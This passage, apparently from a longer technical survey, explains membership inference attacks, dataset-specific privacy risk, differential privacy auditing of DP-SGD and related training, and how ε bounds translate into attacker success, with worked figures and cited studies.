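Two other defences had looked safe partly because they had been tested with unsuitable attacks. HAMP replaces a model's confidence scores with random ones in the same order, which hides the number that LiRA uses. An attack that used only the predicted labels for 18 slightly altered copies of each photo nearly tripled the true positive rate. In self-supervised learning, a network first learns to recognise altered copies of the same unlabelled photo, so wrong labels do not affect it. Photos from a different collection did leave a trace, and an attacker who could inspect the network detected them with a true positive rate of up to 65%.

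The same team also trained models with clipped and noisy updates, the usual method for differential privacy, but with so little noise that the formal ε gave no meaningful guarantee. These models leaked at least 5.5 times less than models of similar accuracy trained with the other defences. All the experiments used CIFAR-10, so the size of the gaps may differ on other datasets.

### The same record in a different dataset

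Each model trains on a new random half of the photos, so Aerni and colleagues' per-photo rate averages over the other photos for a fixed target photo. For someone whose record is in one particular dataset, this average includes datasets that nobody published. In *Lost in the Averages*, Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024) measured what it leaves out.

They studied synthetic data generators, programs that learn the patterns in a table and produce artificial records with similar statistics. One of these, Synthpop, trained on 1,000 people from Adult, a widely used table of US census records. Their attack counts how often certain combinations of attributes occur in the artificial records. They scored it against each of the 1,000 people in two ways:

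- In the usual evaluation, they drew 1,000 new training sets from a pool of about 15,000 people, put the target in half of them, and trained a generator on each.
- In the dataset-specific evaluation, they kept the actual 1,000 people. They trained 500 generators on them, and 500 more with the target replaced by a random person. Otherwise only the generator's own random choices varied.

Each person's score was the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for blind guessing and 1 for perfect separation. People counted as high-risk if their dataset-specific score was above 0.8. The usual evaluation missed 94% of them, giving them a score of 0.8 or less. The miss rate was also 94% for Synthpop on UK census data, and it was 73% for a second generator, Baynet, on Adult.

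Those percentages make the errors look larger than they usually are. A person whose score falls from 0.81 to 0.79 counts as missed, and the typical difference between the two scores was 0.07. The difference was more than 0.1 for 15% of people, and the largest was 0.26. The direction of the error matters more, because averaging pulls the highest risks down and the lowest up. In a follow-up experiment, one person's score ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8 across 15 datasets, and the usual evaluation gave 0.62. Scores can vary like this because a forty-year-old widow, for example, may stand out in one sample of 1,000 people, while another sample includes several people much like her.

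A later version of the paper, in the International Workshop on Data Privacy Management's *DPM 2025 Pre-proceedings* (2025), proves that the usual score is an average of this kind. Fix the target, the attack and its threshold. Each round of the usual evaluation draws a dataset and then trains a model, so by the rules of probability

FPR = E_D [ FPR on dataset D ], and TPR = E_D [ TPR on dataset D ].

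With more rounds, the measured rates therefore approach the mean over datasets and never the rate for the dataset in hand.

The area under the curve can fall below all of the dataset-specific values, so it is not exactly an average of this kind. Suppose that an attack's score for a target is 0 without the target and 1 with it in one dataset, and 10 and 11 in another. Within each dataset the score separates the two cases perfectly, so both areas are 1. In the pooled evaluation, the 1 from a model that trained on the target ranks below the 10 from a model that did not, so the area is only 0.75. An attacker who has no idea which dataset the publisher used would have the same problem, but one who knows roughly what the other records look like would not.

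Guépin and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the whole dataset except whether the target is in it. In attacks on 500 people, this extra knowledge raised the mean dataset-specific score from the ordinary attacker's 0.60 to 0.79, but raised the mean score in the usual evaluation only from 0.60 to 0.64. A publisher who relied on the usual evaluation would therefore also underestimate what a well-informed insider could do.

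The gap between the two evaluations narrowed as datasets grew from 200 to 10,000 people but did not close. A record that is unusual in one large sample is probably unusual in most other large samples too. The gap was also smaller for an image classifier trained on 10,000 photos, where the usual evaluation missed 40% of the high-risk photos.

Ye, Maddi and colleagues (2021), in *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, sort evaluations by what stays fixed from one round to the next:

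| Fixed | Varies | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Target, other records, training run | The attack's success in general |
| The published model | Target | The share of this model's records that the attack finds |
| The target | Other records, training run | One person's exposure in datasets of this kind |
| The target and the other records | Training run | One person's exposure in this dataset |

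If the target and the other records in the last row are also the worst possible, the evaluation resembles the test behind differential privacy. No row fixes both the model and the target, because the attack would then be either right or wrong, with no rate to measure. Measuring the attack's success on one person therefore always requires retraining the model.

*Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods* (2024) describes a way to find the people who need such a test with less computation. The method stores each record's error throughout a single training run and ranks the records by the spread of the middle half of those values. In the paper's tests, this identified the most exposed records better than the final error or attacks with only a few shadow models did. A publisher still does not learn from the ranking how exposed the top records are.

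### Groups, and attacks that disagree

An average attack score can hide high risk for a group, such as patients with a rare disease or speakers of a minority language. Suppose that an attack identifies 40% of the members in a group that makes up 5% of the data, and 2% of everyone else. The overall rate is 3.9%, close to the 2% for everyone else. False positives can also be concentrated in one group. If they all fall in this group, an overall false positive rate of 0.1% means a rate of 2% within it.

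Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*, found statistically significant differences in vulnerability between groups in realistic settings. They also warned that careless comparisons exaggerate these differences. The problem arises with small groups. If a score carries no information and the threshold is chosen to maximize TPR − FPR, the result averages about 0.01 with 5,000 members and 5,000 non-members. With 50 of each, it averages about 0.12, which makes the small group appear badly exposed. Researchers need to choose the threshold on separate data or compare the result with what chance would produce.

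Different attacks also identify different records as exposed. Ye and colleagues looked for records that an attack using comparison models could detect but an attack with a common threshold, which needs less compute, could not. On those records, the strongest attack's area under the curve was as high as 0.984. A publisher who tested only the common-threshold attack would have considered them safe.

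Even a single attack may flag different people from run to run. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the records LiRA flags at very low false positive rates are not consistently the same when the model is retrained, though its ranking of records by likelihood ratio is more stable. Jebreel and colleagues treat this inconsistency as a reason to distrust any single accusation.

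That is a sound warning to an attacker, but the risk can still be real. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 10% chance of being flagged whenever a model trains on their data. Two runs will flag about 100 people each, with only about 10 in common. The lists look unreliable even though each person's risk is the same in both runs.

### Large language models

Training hundreds of shadow models takes little compute for models of small photos but an enormous amount for large language models. For years, researchers therefore relied on attacks that didn't use shadow models, and these often did no better than guessing. Some studies reported areas under the curve of about 0.8, but they compared texts written before a model's training cut-off with texts written after it, so the attacks could succeed by recognising when a text was written, without detecting whether the model had trained on it.

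For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 language models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random halves of pools of up to 100 million web texts, and attacked them with LiRA. For models that saw each text once, as is common in large training runs, the area under the curve was between 0.55 and 0.70. This area did not rise steadily with model size. The 85-million-parameter model was the most exposed, and the largest was among the least exposed.

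Repetition increased the exposure. The attack scored 0.62 against a model with 44 million parameters after one pass through its data, and 0.74 when the model made two passes through half the data, which is the same amount of training. Texts used late in training were more exposed than those used early. The attack's success did not correlate with whether the model could be made to reproduce the text, so a low membership score does not rule out copying.

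These results support the view that membership inference against large language models is weak on average, but they are much weaker evidence about the most exposed texts. If 1 in 10,000 of 50 million training texts were completely exposed and the rest were safe, 5,000 texts would be affected, yet the area under the curve would be only 0.50005. Production models are also many times larger than the largest model in the study, and the results varied unevenly with model size, so they give little basis for extrapolating to production models.

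### Is membership inference a weak threat?

Jebreel and colleagues use such weak averages to argue more broadly that membership inference is a poor measure of privacy and leads publishers to give up accuracy for unnecessary protection. Domingo-Ferrer, one of the three, told the International Workshop on Data Privacy Management in 2025 that differential privacy with meaningful parameters can lower a model's accuracy by more than ten percentage points. The three write that even one point can matter in medicine.

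Their case rests on a review of 13 well-known attacks on 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Besides the potential to disclose something sensitive, they require four things of an attack:

| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| The model's accuracy on its training data exceeds that on new data by at most 10 points | 10 of the 37 combinations with enough information |
| The model's accuracy is within 5% of the best known | 12 of 50 |
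| At least 95% of the accusations are right if one candidate in ten is a member | 16 of 61 |
| The attack needs at most one extra model and modest computing power | 5 of 13 attacks |

No attack met all four at once. The first two rows are a serious criticism of the research, because many attacks succeeded against models that had largely memorised their data and that no company would use. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* similarly finds that LiRA is less reliable when it labels a record a member if few candidates are members and the developer either takes ordinary steps against memorisation or starts from a model trained on other data.

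Some of the requirements are harder to defend. Carlini and colleagues needed six minutes to train one CIFAR-10 model, so training 256 shadow models takes about a day on the same equipment. The review rates this amount of computing as high because it exceeds what the target model needed for training, but a day of computing would not deter an insurer. It is an obstacle only when the target model takes a lot of computing to train. The accuracy requirement for CIFAR-10 is 94.5%. None of the models that Aerni and colleagues trained on private photos alone reached that, so a publisher without suitable outside data would fall outside the review.

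The first requirement is itself an average. If half a percent of a training set is mislabelled and the model memorises exactly those records, its accuracy on the training data rises by half a point. The model would easily pass as free of overfitting while exposing all those people. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* proposes the ratio of a model's error on new data to its error on training data as a warning sign. This ratio tracks LiRA's overall success and takes no extra computation, but a few memorised records hardly change it either.

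Jebreel and colleagues measure whether an outsider with limited means could identify members of a good model's training set with near certainty. Aerni and colleagues measure how often a well-informed attacker could recognise the most exposed record. A model can therefore pass the first test even if a well-informed attacker could often recognise its most exposed record.

On precision, the two can be compared directly. These are the figures for the photo with a true positive rate of 99.9% at a false positive rate of 0.1%:

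| Share of candidates who are members | Chance that "in" is right |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 50% |

At 10%, the most exposed photo passes the review's 95% threshold, while the typical photo is far below it. At 0.1%, even the most exposed person could plausibly deny having been in the data. A hospital whose patients come from one small town is close to the first row, and a company that trains on a thin sample of the web is at or below the last row.

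## Why do proven and measured privacy differ?

A proof of differential privacy gives an upper limit on a mechanism's true ε, and a successful attack gives a lower limit. These limits can be far apart. The models Aerni and colleagues trained with clipped and noisy updates leaked the least in their comparison, although the proven ε was so large that it guaranteed almost nothing.

### Training with clipped gradients and noise

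Most developers who train a neural network with differential privacy use differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Like ordinary gradient descent, it adjusts the parameters in small steps, using gradients, the corrections that reduce the model's error. Each step works as follows:

1. Put each record in the batch with probability q, independently of the others.
2. Compute the gradient of every record in the batch.
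3. Clip the gradients, by shrinking any that is longer than a limit C to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add normal noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by the expected batch size, and move the parameters by a small multiple of the result.

Clipping limits how far one record can move the sum, as the cap on incomes did for the average. Neighbouring datasets in this literature usually differ by one added or removed record.

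Suppose that training takes 100 steps, every record takes part in each step, and σ is 10. Adding a record moves each noisy sum by at most C, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. An attacker who sees all 100 updates can add them up, which multiplies the shift by 100 and the noise by only 10. The attacker must therefore tell apart two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. For curves μ standard deviations apart, the smallest valid δ for a given ε is

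δ = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ).

With μ = 1 and δ = 0.00001, ε is 4.4. Calculating a guarantee for each of the 100 steps and adding them up would give an ε of about 45 for the same training. ε also depends on the type of neighbour. Replacing a record can move the sum by 2C, which doubles μ and raises ε from 4.4 to 10.

If each training step uses only a random fraction q of the records, ε is lower because the attacker doesn't know which steps used a given record. For accurate neural networks, adding up the ε of every step gives a total above 10,000. Better accounting methods, starting in 2016, brought that total below 10 without any change to the training algorithm.

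Developers hope the true value is lower still, because adding noise to lower it makes models less accurate. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, cite 2022 results for CIFAR-10. Private training reached about 60% accuracy at ε = 1 and needed ε of about 8 to pass 80%, while training without privacy reached over 99%.

### From an attack to a lower bound

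A privacy audit uses the differential privacy inequality in reverse. Since TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ for every attack, an attack with known error rates proves that

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

Exchanging the two datasets in the inequality gives a second bound, ln((1 − FPR − δ)/(1 − TPR)), and the auditor reports the larger of the two bounds. To measure TPR and FPR, the auditor trains many models on a dataset D and many on D plus one extra record, then guesses for each model whether it was trained on that record.

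In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) measured the privacy of models trained on CIFAR-10 with a proven ε of 4 and δ = 0.00001. The extra record was a random photo, and they used Yeom and colleagues' attack, which guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's error on it is small. The attack had a true positive rate of 1.7% and a false positive rate of 0.2%. Taken at face value, these rates give a measured ε of ln((0.017 − 0.00001)/0.002) = 2.14.

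But a rate of 0.2% is only two false alarms in 1,000 runs, which could easily be luck. With 1,000 runs on each dataset, the 95% confidence limits are at most 0.72% for the false positive rate and at least 0.99% for the true positive rate. The audit therefore establishes only that

ε ≥ ln((0.0099 − 0.00001)/0.0072) ≈ 0.32,

close to the 0.31 that Nasr and colleagues report.

The number of runs also limits what an audit can show. An attack that guessed correctly in all 1,000 runs on each dataset would prove only that ε is at least 5.6. To confirm an ε of 8, an auditor would need about 11,000 runs on each dataset with no mistakes.

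*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) reduced the number of runs by using the fact that DP-SGD adds normal noise. Suppose an attack is wrong 30% of the time on both datasets. Without further assumptions, this shows only that ε is at least ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. If the attacker's evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, the same error rates put their centres 1.05 standard deviations apart, which means ε is about 4.6 at δ = 0.00001. Fewer runs are needed because the auditor can infer the rare, revealing outputs from the common ones without observing them.

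### Chosen records, chosen gradients and chosen datasets

Before these audits, some researchers had argued that language models trained with an ε of 100,000 might be safe in practice, because attacks on them failed. The 2021 team tested that reasoning by giving the attacker more and more power:

| What the auditor chooses | What the auditor sees | Data | Proven ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
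| Nothing: the extra record is random | The model's error on the record | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.31 |
| An extra record designed to be noticeable | The model after every step | Shopping records | 2 | 0.25 |
| A new extra record at every step | The model after every step | Shopping records | 2 | 0.37 |
| The extra record's gradient | The model after every step | An ordinary dataset | 1 | 0.3 |
| The gradient and the whole dataset | The model after every step | Artificial | 4 | 3.6 |

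The measured value rises from 8% of the proven value in the first row to 90% in the last. In the last row, the team gave every ordinary record the label that the untrained model already assigned to it, so these records had no effect on the parameters. They also set the training step size to zero so that noise could not build up in the model. This left only the extra record's gradient and the noise. The 2023 paper describes this worst case as an empty dataset, one of the examples that Aubinais and colleagues call pathological.

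The 2023 audit found that the measured ε of DP-SGD nearly matched the proven one on ordinary datasets too, as long as the auditor chose the extra gradient and saw every update. This weakens the objection to worst-case definitions. The audit needed only two training runs. The paper also rejected an earlier suggestion that leakage depends on the dataset, and attributed the apparent dependence to attacks weaker than the definition allows.

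Proven and measured privacy differ because of step 4 of the algorithm, where the amount of noise depends on C and not on the data. An attacker who knows the other records can calculate their gradients and subtract most of their effect, so those records give little protection. A small gradient can still protect a person. In the example with 100 steps, a record whose gradient is always a tenth of the limit moves the total by only 0.1 standard deviations. Its ε is 0.34, compared with 4.4 for the worst record.

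A natural record rarely produces the gradient that would help an attacker most at every step. Attackers can most realistically choose gradients in federated learning, where participants compute updates on their own devices and send them to a central server. An attacker can pose as a participant and send any update.

### Three causes of a gap

The example with 100 steps can separate the causes, because its true ε is known:

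| Calculation | ε at δ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|
| Adding up the guarantees of the 100 steps | 45 |
| Exact value for the worst record | 4.4 |
| Typical lower bound from the best attack on that record, with 1,000 runs on each dataset | 1.4 |
| Exact value for a record with a tenth of the maximum gradient | 0.34 |

The proven bound fell from 45 to 4.4 because the earlier accounting was loose. The training was already that private, and better mathematics was enough to prove it. The 2023 audit shows that better accounting can improve the bound for DP-SGD only slightly when the attacker sees every update.

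The measured value drops from 4.4 to 1.4 because the audit is weak. The privacy loss is still 4.4, but the auditor has too few runs to prove it. A publisher who relied on the 1.4 would underestimate the loss by a factor of about three, even though no attack on the model could have been more skilful. A poorly chosen attack also makes the measured loss too low, and someone could find a better one at any time.

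The per-instance loss of 0.34 is lower because this record is not the worst case, and here the extra protection is real. That protection applies only to this record, and only while its gradients stay small. Like any per-instance loss, the value is itself private, so the publisher cannot simply announce it.

The gap is harder to explain when only the final model is released, since the standard proof assumes that the attacker sees the model after every step. Researchers can prove a smaller ε for the final model alone for some simple models whose error has a single lowest point, but no general method exists for neural networks. A 2021 study found that an attacker who had planted a record learned almost as much from the final model as from all the intermediate ones. According to Modi and colleagues, later audits using only the final model came close to the proven ε, so hiding the intermediate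 models does not guarantee a much lower ε.

### Measured privacy as a goal

Modi and colleagues classify audits by whether the auditor sees every intermediate model or only the final one, and whether the auditor can choose gradients or only records. They consider the most realistic auditor to be one who can plant a record but sees only the final model. A developer can enforce these limits by computing all gradients in-house and keeping intermediate models secret.

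One proposal is that developers try to lower the measured ε as well as the proven ε. The measured value, called empirical privacy or ε_lb, is the largest lower bound on ε that any attack in a stated collection achieves on any dataset and planted record. If the collection contained every attack, ε_lb would equal the true ε. In practice the collection is incomplete, so a new attack can raise ε_lb.

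The choice of planted record alone makes a large difference. These are the values for models trained with a proven ε of 10, with 200 training runs on each dataset:

| Planted record | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photos |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image with a wrong label | 2.45 | 0.47 |
| Image altered step by step to mislead the model | 3.03 | 1.14 |
| Artificial image along the direction in which the data vary least | 3.46 | 2.93 |

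An auditor who tried only mislabelled photos would have estimated ε for CIFAR-10 at about a sixth of the value found with an artificial image.

The team then added a filter to DP-SGD that scores every record after each pass through the data, for example by its largest gradient coordinate, and drops the five highest-scoring records in each class. With the filter, every value in the table fell to 0.07 or less, except the value for mislabelled digits, which fell to 0.69. The filter discarded 8% of the digits and 10% of the photos, and accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point.

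The filter leaves the proven ε at 10. Suppose the records in D have scores of 5, 4 and 3, and the planted record has a score of 9. Dropping the top record leaves 4 and 3 without the planted record and 5, 4 and 3 with it, so the two datasets still differ by one record. Each record's score depends only on that record and the noisy model, so the same argument works after every pass. The datasets now differ by the record with a score of 5, which is more ordinary than the planted record and therefore harder to detect.

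The measured value can therefore fall to almost zero while the proof stays the same, but this does not show whether the true ε has fallen. An attacker who could choose gradients exploited the filter by planting 500 records with strong gradients in one direction and 600 with slightly weaker gradients in the opposite direction, so that the two groups cancelled out. The filter removed the first group, so the second was no longer cancelled out, and the measured value rose from 4.43 to 27.26. This does not violate the proven ε of 10, which applies to one record, because the attack used hundreds.

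The records the filter drops often come from minorities. In a test with coloured digits, a quarter of each class had the less common colour. Without the filter, the measured ε was 0.043 for a planted digit in the common colour and 1.145 for one in the less common colour. When the less common colour made up only 0.5% of a class, the filter removed all of those digits from training. A person whose record is removed faces little privacy risk from the model, but the model also learns nothing from people like them.

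Modi and colleagues are unusually open about the statistics behind such numbers. Auditors often try many thresholds and report the best one, measured on the same models that they used to choose it. They also often assume bell curves where the assumption does not hold. For example, suppose that a record takes part in the only training step with probability one half. No output can then be more than twice as likely without the record as with it, but the bell-curve formula allows any ratio. For 1,000 models trained on handwritten digits with a proven ε of 10 and a blank image as the planted record, the choice of method gave four different answers:

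| | Threshold chosen on the same models | Threshold chosen on a separate half |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curves assumed | 4.01 | 2.31 |
| No such assumption | 1.44 | 0.89 |

Only 0.89 is a proven lower bound, though 4.01 may be closer to the true value. The values in the table of planted records rely on both shortcuts, so they are best read as comparisons.

### When the measured value is higher

An audit can also find a larger ε than the proof allows. The 2023 team used this to detect programming errors, such as incorrect clipping or noise. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports a problem in the analysis. The standard proof covers the noisy sum in step 4, but the developer then divides that sum by the batch size or its expected value. Division is harmless post-processing only if the divisor does not depend on the private data, and this condition fails when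 neighbours differ by the addition of a record.

Suppose that every record takes part in each step and the developer divides the noisy sum of gradients by the number of records. With 1,000 records, the noise in each parameter is 0.1% larger than with 1,001. This difference is too small to detect from one parameter, but an attacker who knows the other records can use an update to ten million parameters to estimate the size of the noise to within about 0.02%. The attacker can then tell 1,000 records from 1,001 about 99% of the time. The leak grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with the number of records. With a million records, the attacker learns almost nothing from a single update, but after 10,000 updates would be right about 59% of the time from the size of the noise alone.

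Wang and colleagues calculate that, in some cases, an attacker who identifies half of the members wrongly flags fewer than 20% of non-members, compared with more than 40% in the earlier analysis. They audited four published training methods, three of which use Opacus, Meta's software library for DP-SGD. All four leaked more than the upper bound from the standard analysis. The audits used small datasets, where one record changes the divisor most, so the excess leakage in large deployments may be much smaller. The divisor in Opacus is the actual batch size in version 0.13.0, the expected size in later versions, and the expected size rounded down in the 1.5 versions.

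A developer can avoid the leak by dividing by a fixed number chosen without looking at the data. Dividing by the expected batch size is also safe if neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one record, because they then have the same number of records, but ε is larger under replacement. The algorithm that Modi and colleagues describe divides by the expected batch size and defines neighbours by adding or removing a record, so its proven ε of 10 holds only if the number of records is treated as public and fixed.

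### Language models that have already been trained

Training even two copies of a large language model for an audit is usually too expensive. In 2023, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski devised an audit that needs only one training run. The developer tosses a coin for each of many planted records to decide whether to include it, and the auditor guesses which were included. This saves computation but can be much less sensitive. Using this method with 500 mislabelled photos, Modi and colleagues measured an ε of only 0.20 when the proven ε was 10.

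*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a new training run by using random strings already in the training data. Web pages and computer code contain many cryptographic hashes, shortened links and cryptocurrency addresses. The methods for generating these strings are public, so an auditor can produce any number of new ones that were just as likely to appear. This avoids the mistake of comparing texts from before and after a cut-off date.

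For each real string, the auditor generates, say, 99 others, and checks how highly the model ranks the real one. By chance, it would come first 1% of the time. If replacing one string with another can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, an auditor who picks one of c equally likely candidates is right with probability at most

e^ε/(e^ε + c − 1).

With 100 candidates, the real string can rank first at most 2.7% of the time at ε = 1 and 17% at ε = 3. If it ranked first 30% of the time, ε would have to be at least 3.7, ignoring sampling error. Rossi and colleagues report that their method gives higher lower bounds on ε than the audit with one training run and needs fewer strings. They also allow the real string to count as found if it ranks among the top few.

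Even heavily filtered training collections contain thousands of random strings that auditors can test, and a model can only learn these by memorising them. But a random string in a piece of code may be less exposed than an unusual medical record. So although a successful audit proves that the model leaks, a failed one is little evidence that the records people care about most are safe.

### What ε implies for an attacker who knows less

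The 100 candidates were equally likely. In most real attacks, some guesses are better than others. Let p be the probability that an attacker's guess about a person is right before the release, so that the odds are p/(1 − p). If δ = 0, the output can multiply these odds by at most e^ε. Converting the odds back to a probability gives a ceiling of

e^ε/(e^ε − 1 + 1/p)

on the chance that the guess is right after the release. With p = 1/c, this is the formula for c equally likely candidates. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Worst Case*, prove a version for attacks on many people at once. The ceilings are:

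| Chance of a correct guess before the release | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2, such as membership with even odds | 73% | 95% | 99.97% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.7% | 17% | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000, such as a random four-digit PIN | 0.03% | 0.2% | 23% |
| 1 in a million, such as a random six-digit code | 0.0003% | 0.002% | 0.3% |

An ε of 8 gives almost no protection against an attacker choosing between only two possibilities, but it substantially protects a random six-digit code. This helps explain why models with a large ε often withstand data extraction. Unlike Lowy and colleagues' explanation, this one allows the attacker to know, or even to have chosen, every record except those under attack.

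Swanberg and colleagues show that when an attacker has several targets, the number of correct guesses is no higher, in distribution, than the number of heads from independent coin tosses, each landing heads with the probability in the formula. If 1,000 people have random six-digit codes, the attacker can recover at most about three on average at ε = 8. With a million people, the limit is about 3,000, so a low risk for each person can still mean many victims.

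The bound requires the targets' records to be independent before the release. It also depends on a realistic p, the attacker's chance of guessing correctly without the release. Many people choose their PINs badly, and for such a PIN p may be 1 in 10.

Using p averages over what the attacker doesn't know, but it leaves the mechanism and its ε unchanged, unlike definitions that build such an average into the guarantee. If the attacker learns more about someone, p rises and so does the ceiling, but the factor e^ε still applies. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for membership, a mechanism satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0 if and only if the odds stay within these limits for every dataset, every target and every p, against an attacker who knows all the other records.

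The attacker who can gain the most from a release starts with p = 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)), which is 1.8% at ε = 8. This attacker could go from 1.8% to 98.2%, a gain of tanh(ε/4), the same expression as the ceiling on Δ. Testing only attackers who start at 50% would miss this, since they can gain at most 50 percentage points.

When δ is above 0, the formula can fail for a rare output. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, avoid this problem by using the mechanism's whole curve of error rates. They show that if an attacker's best guess before the release is right with probability p, the probability of success after the release is at most the highest true positive rate possible at a false positive rate of p. This bound applies to guesses about a hidden attribute or a whole record.

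Much of the apparent risk at a large ε comes from summarising the whole privacy curve in one number. For the state-level data from the 2020 US Census, with ε = 10.6 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, a standard conversion from ε allows an attacker to gain more than 99 percentage points, while the curve limits the gain to 52. For a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, Kulynych and colleagues put the gain below 0.001 points, which looks too low. If the curve is close to the one for distinguishing two normal distributions with a maximum gain of 52 points, their formula allows the attacker's success to rise from 0.01% to about 1%, still far below the 80% that the formula would give with ε alone. Using the curve, a developer could reach the same level of risk with about 20% less noise, which raised accuracy from 52% to 70% in one text-classification test.
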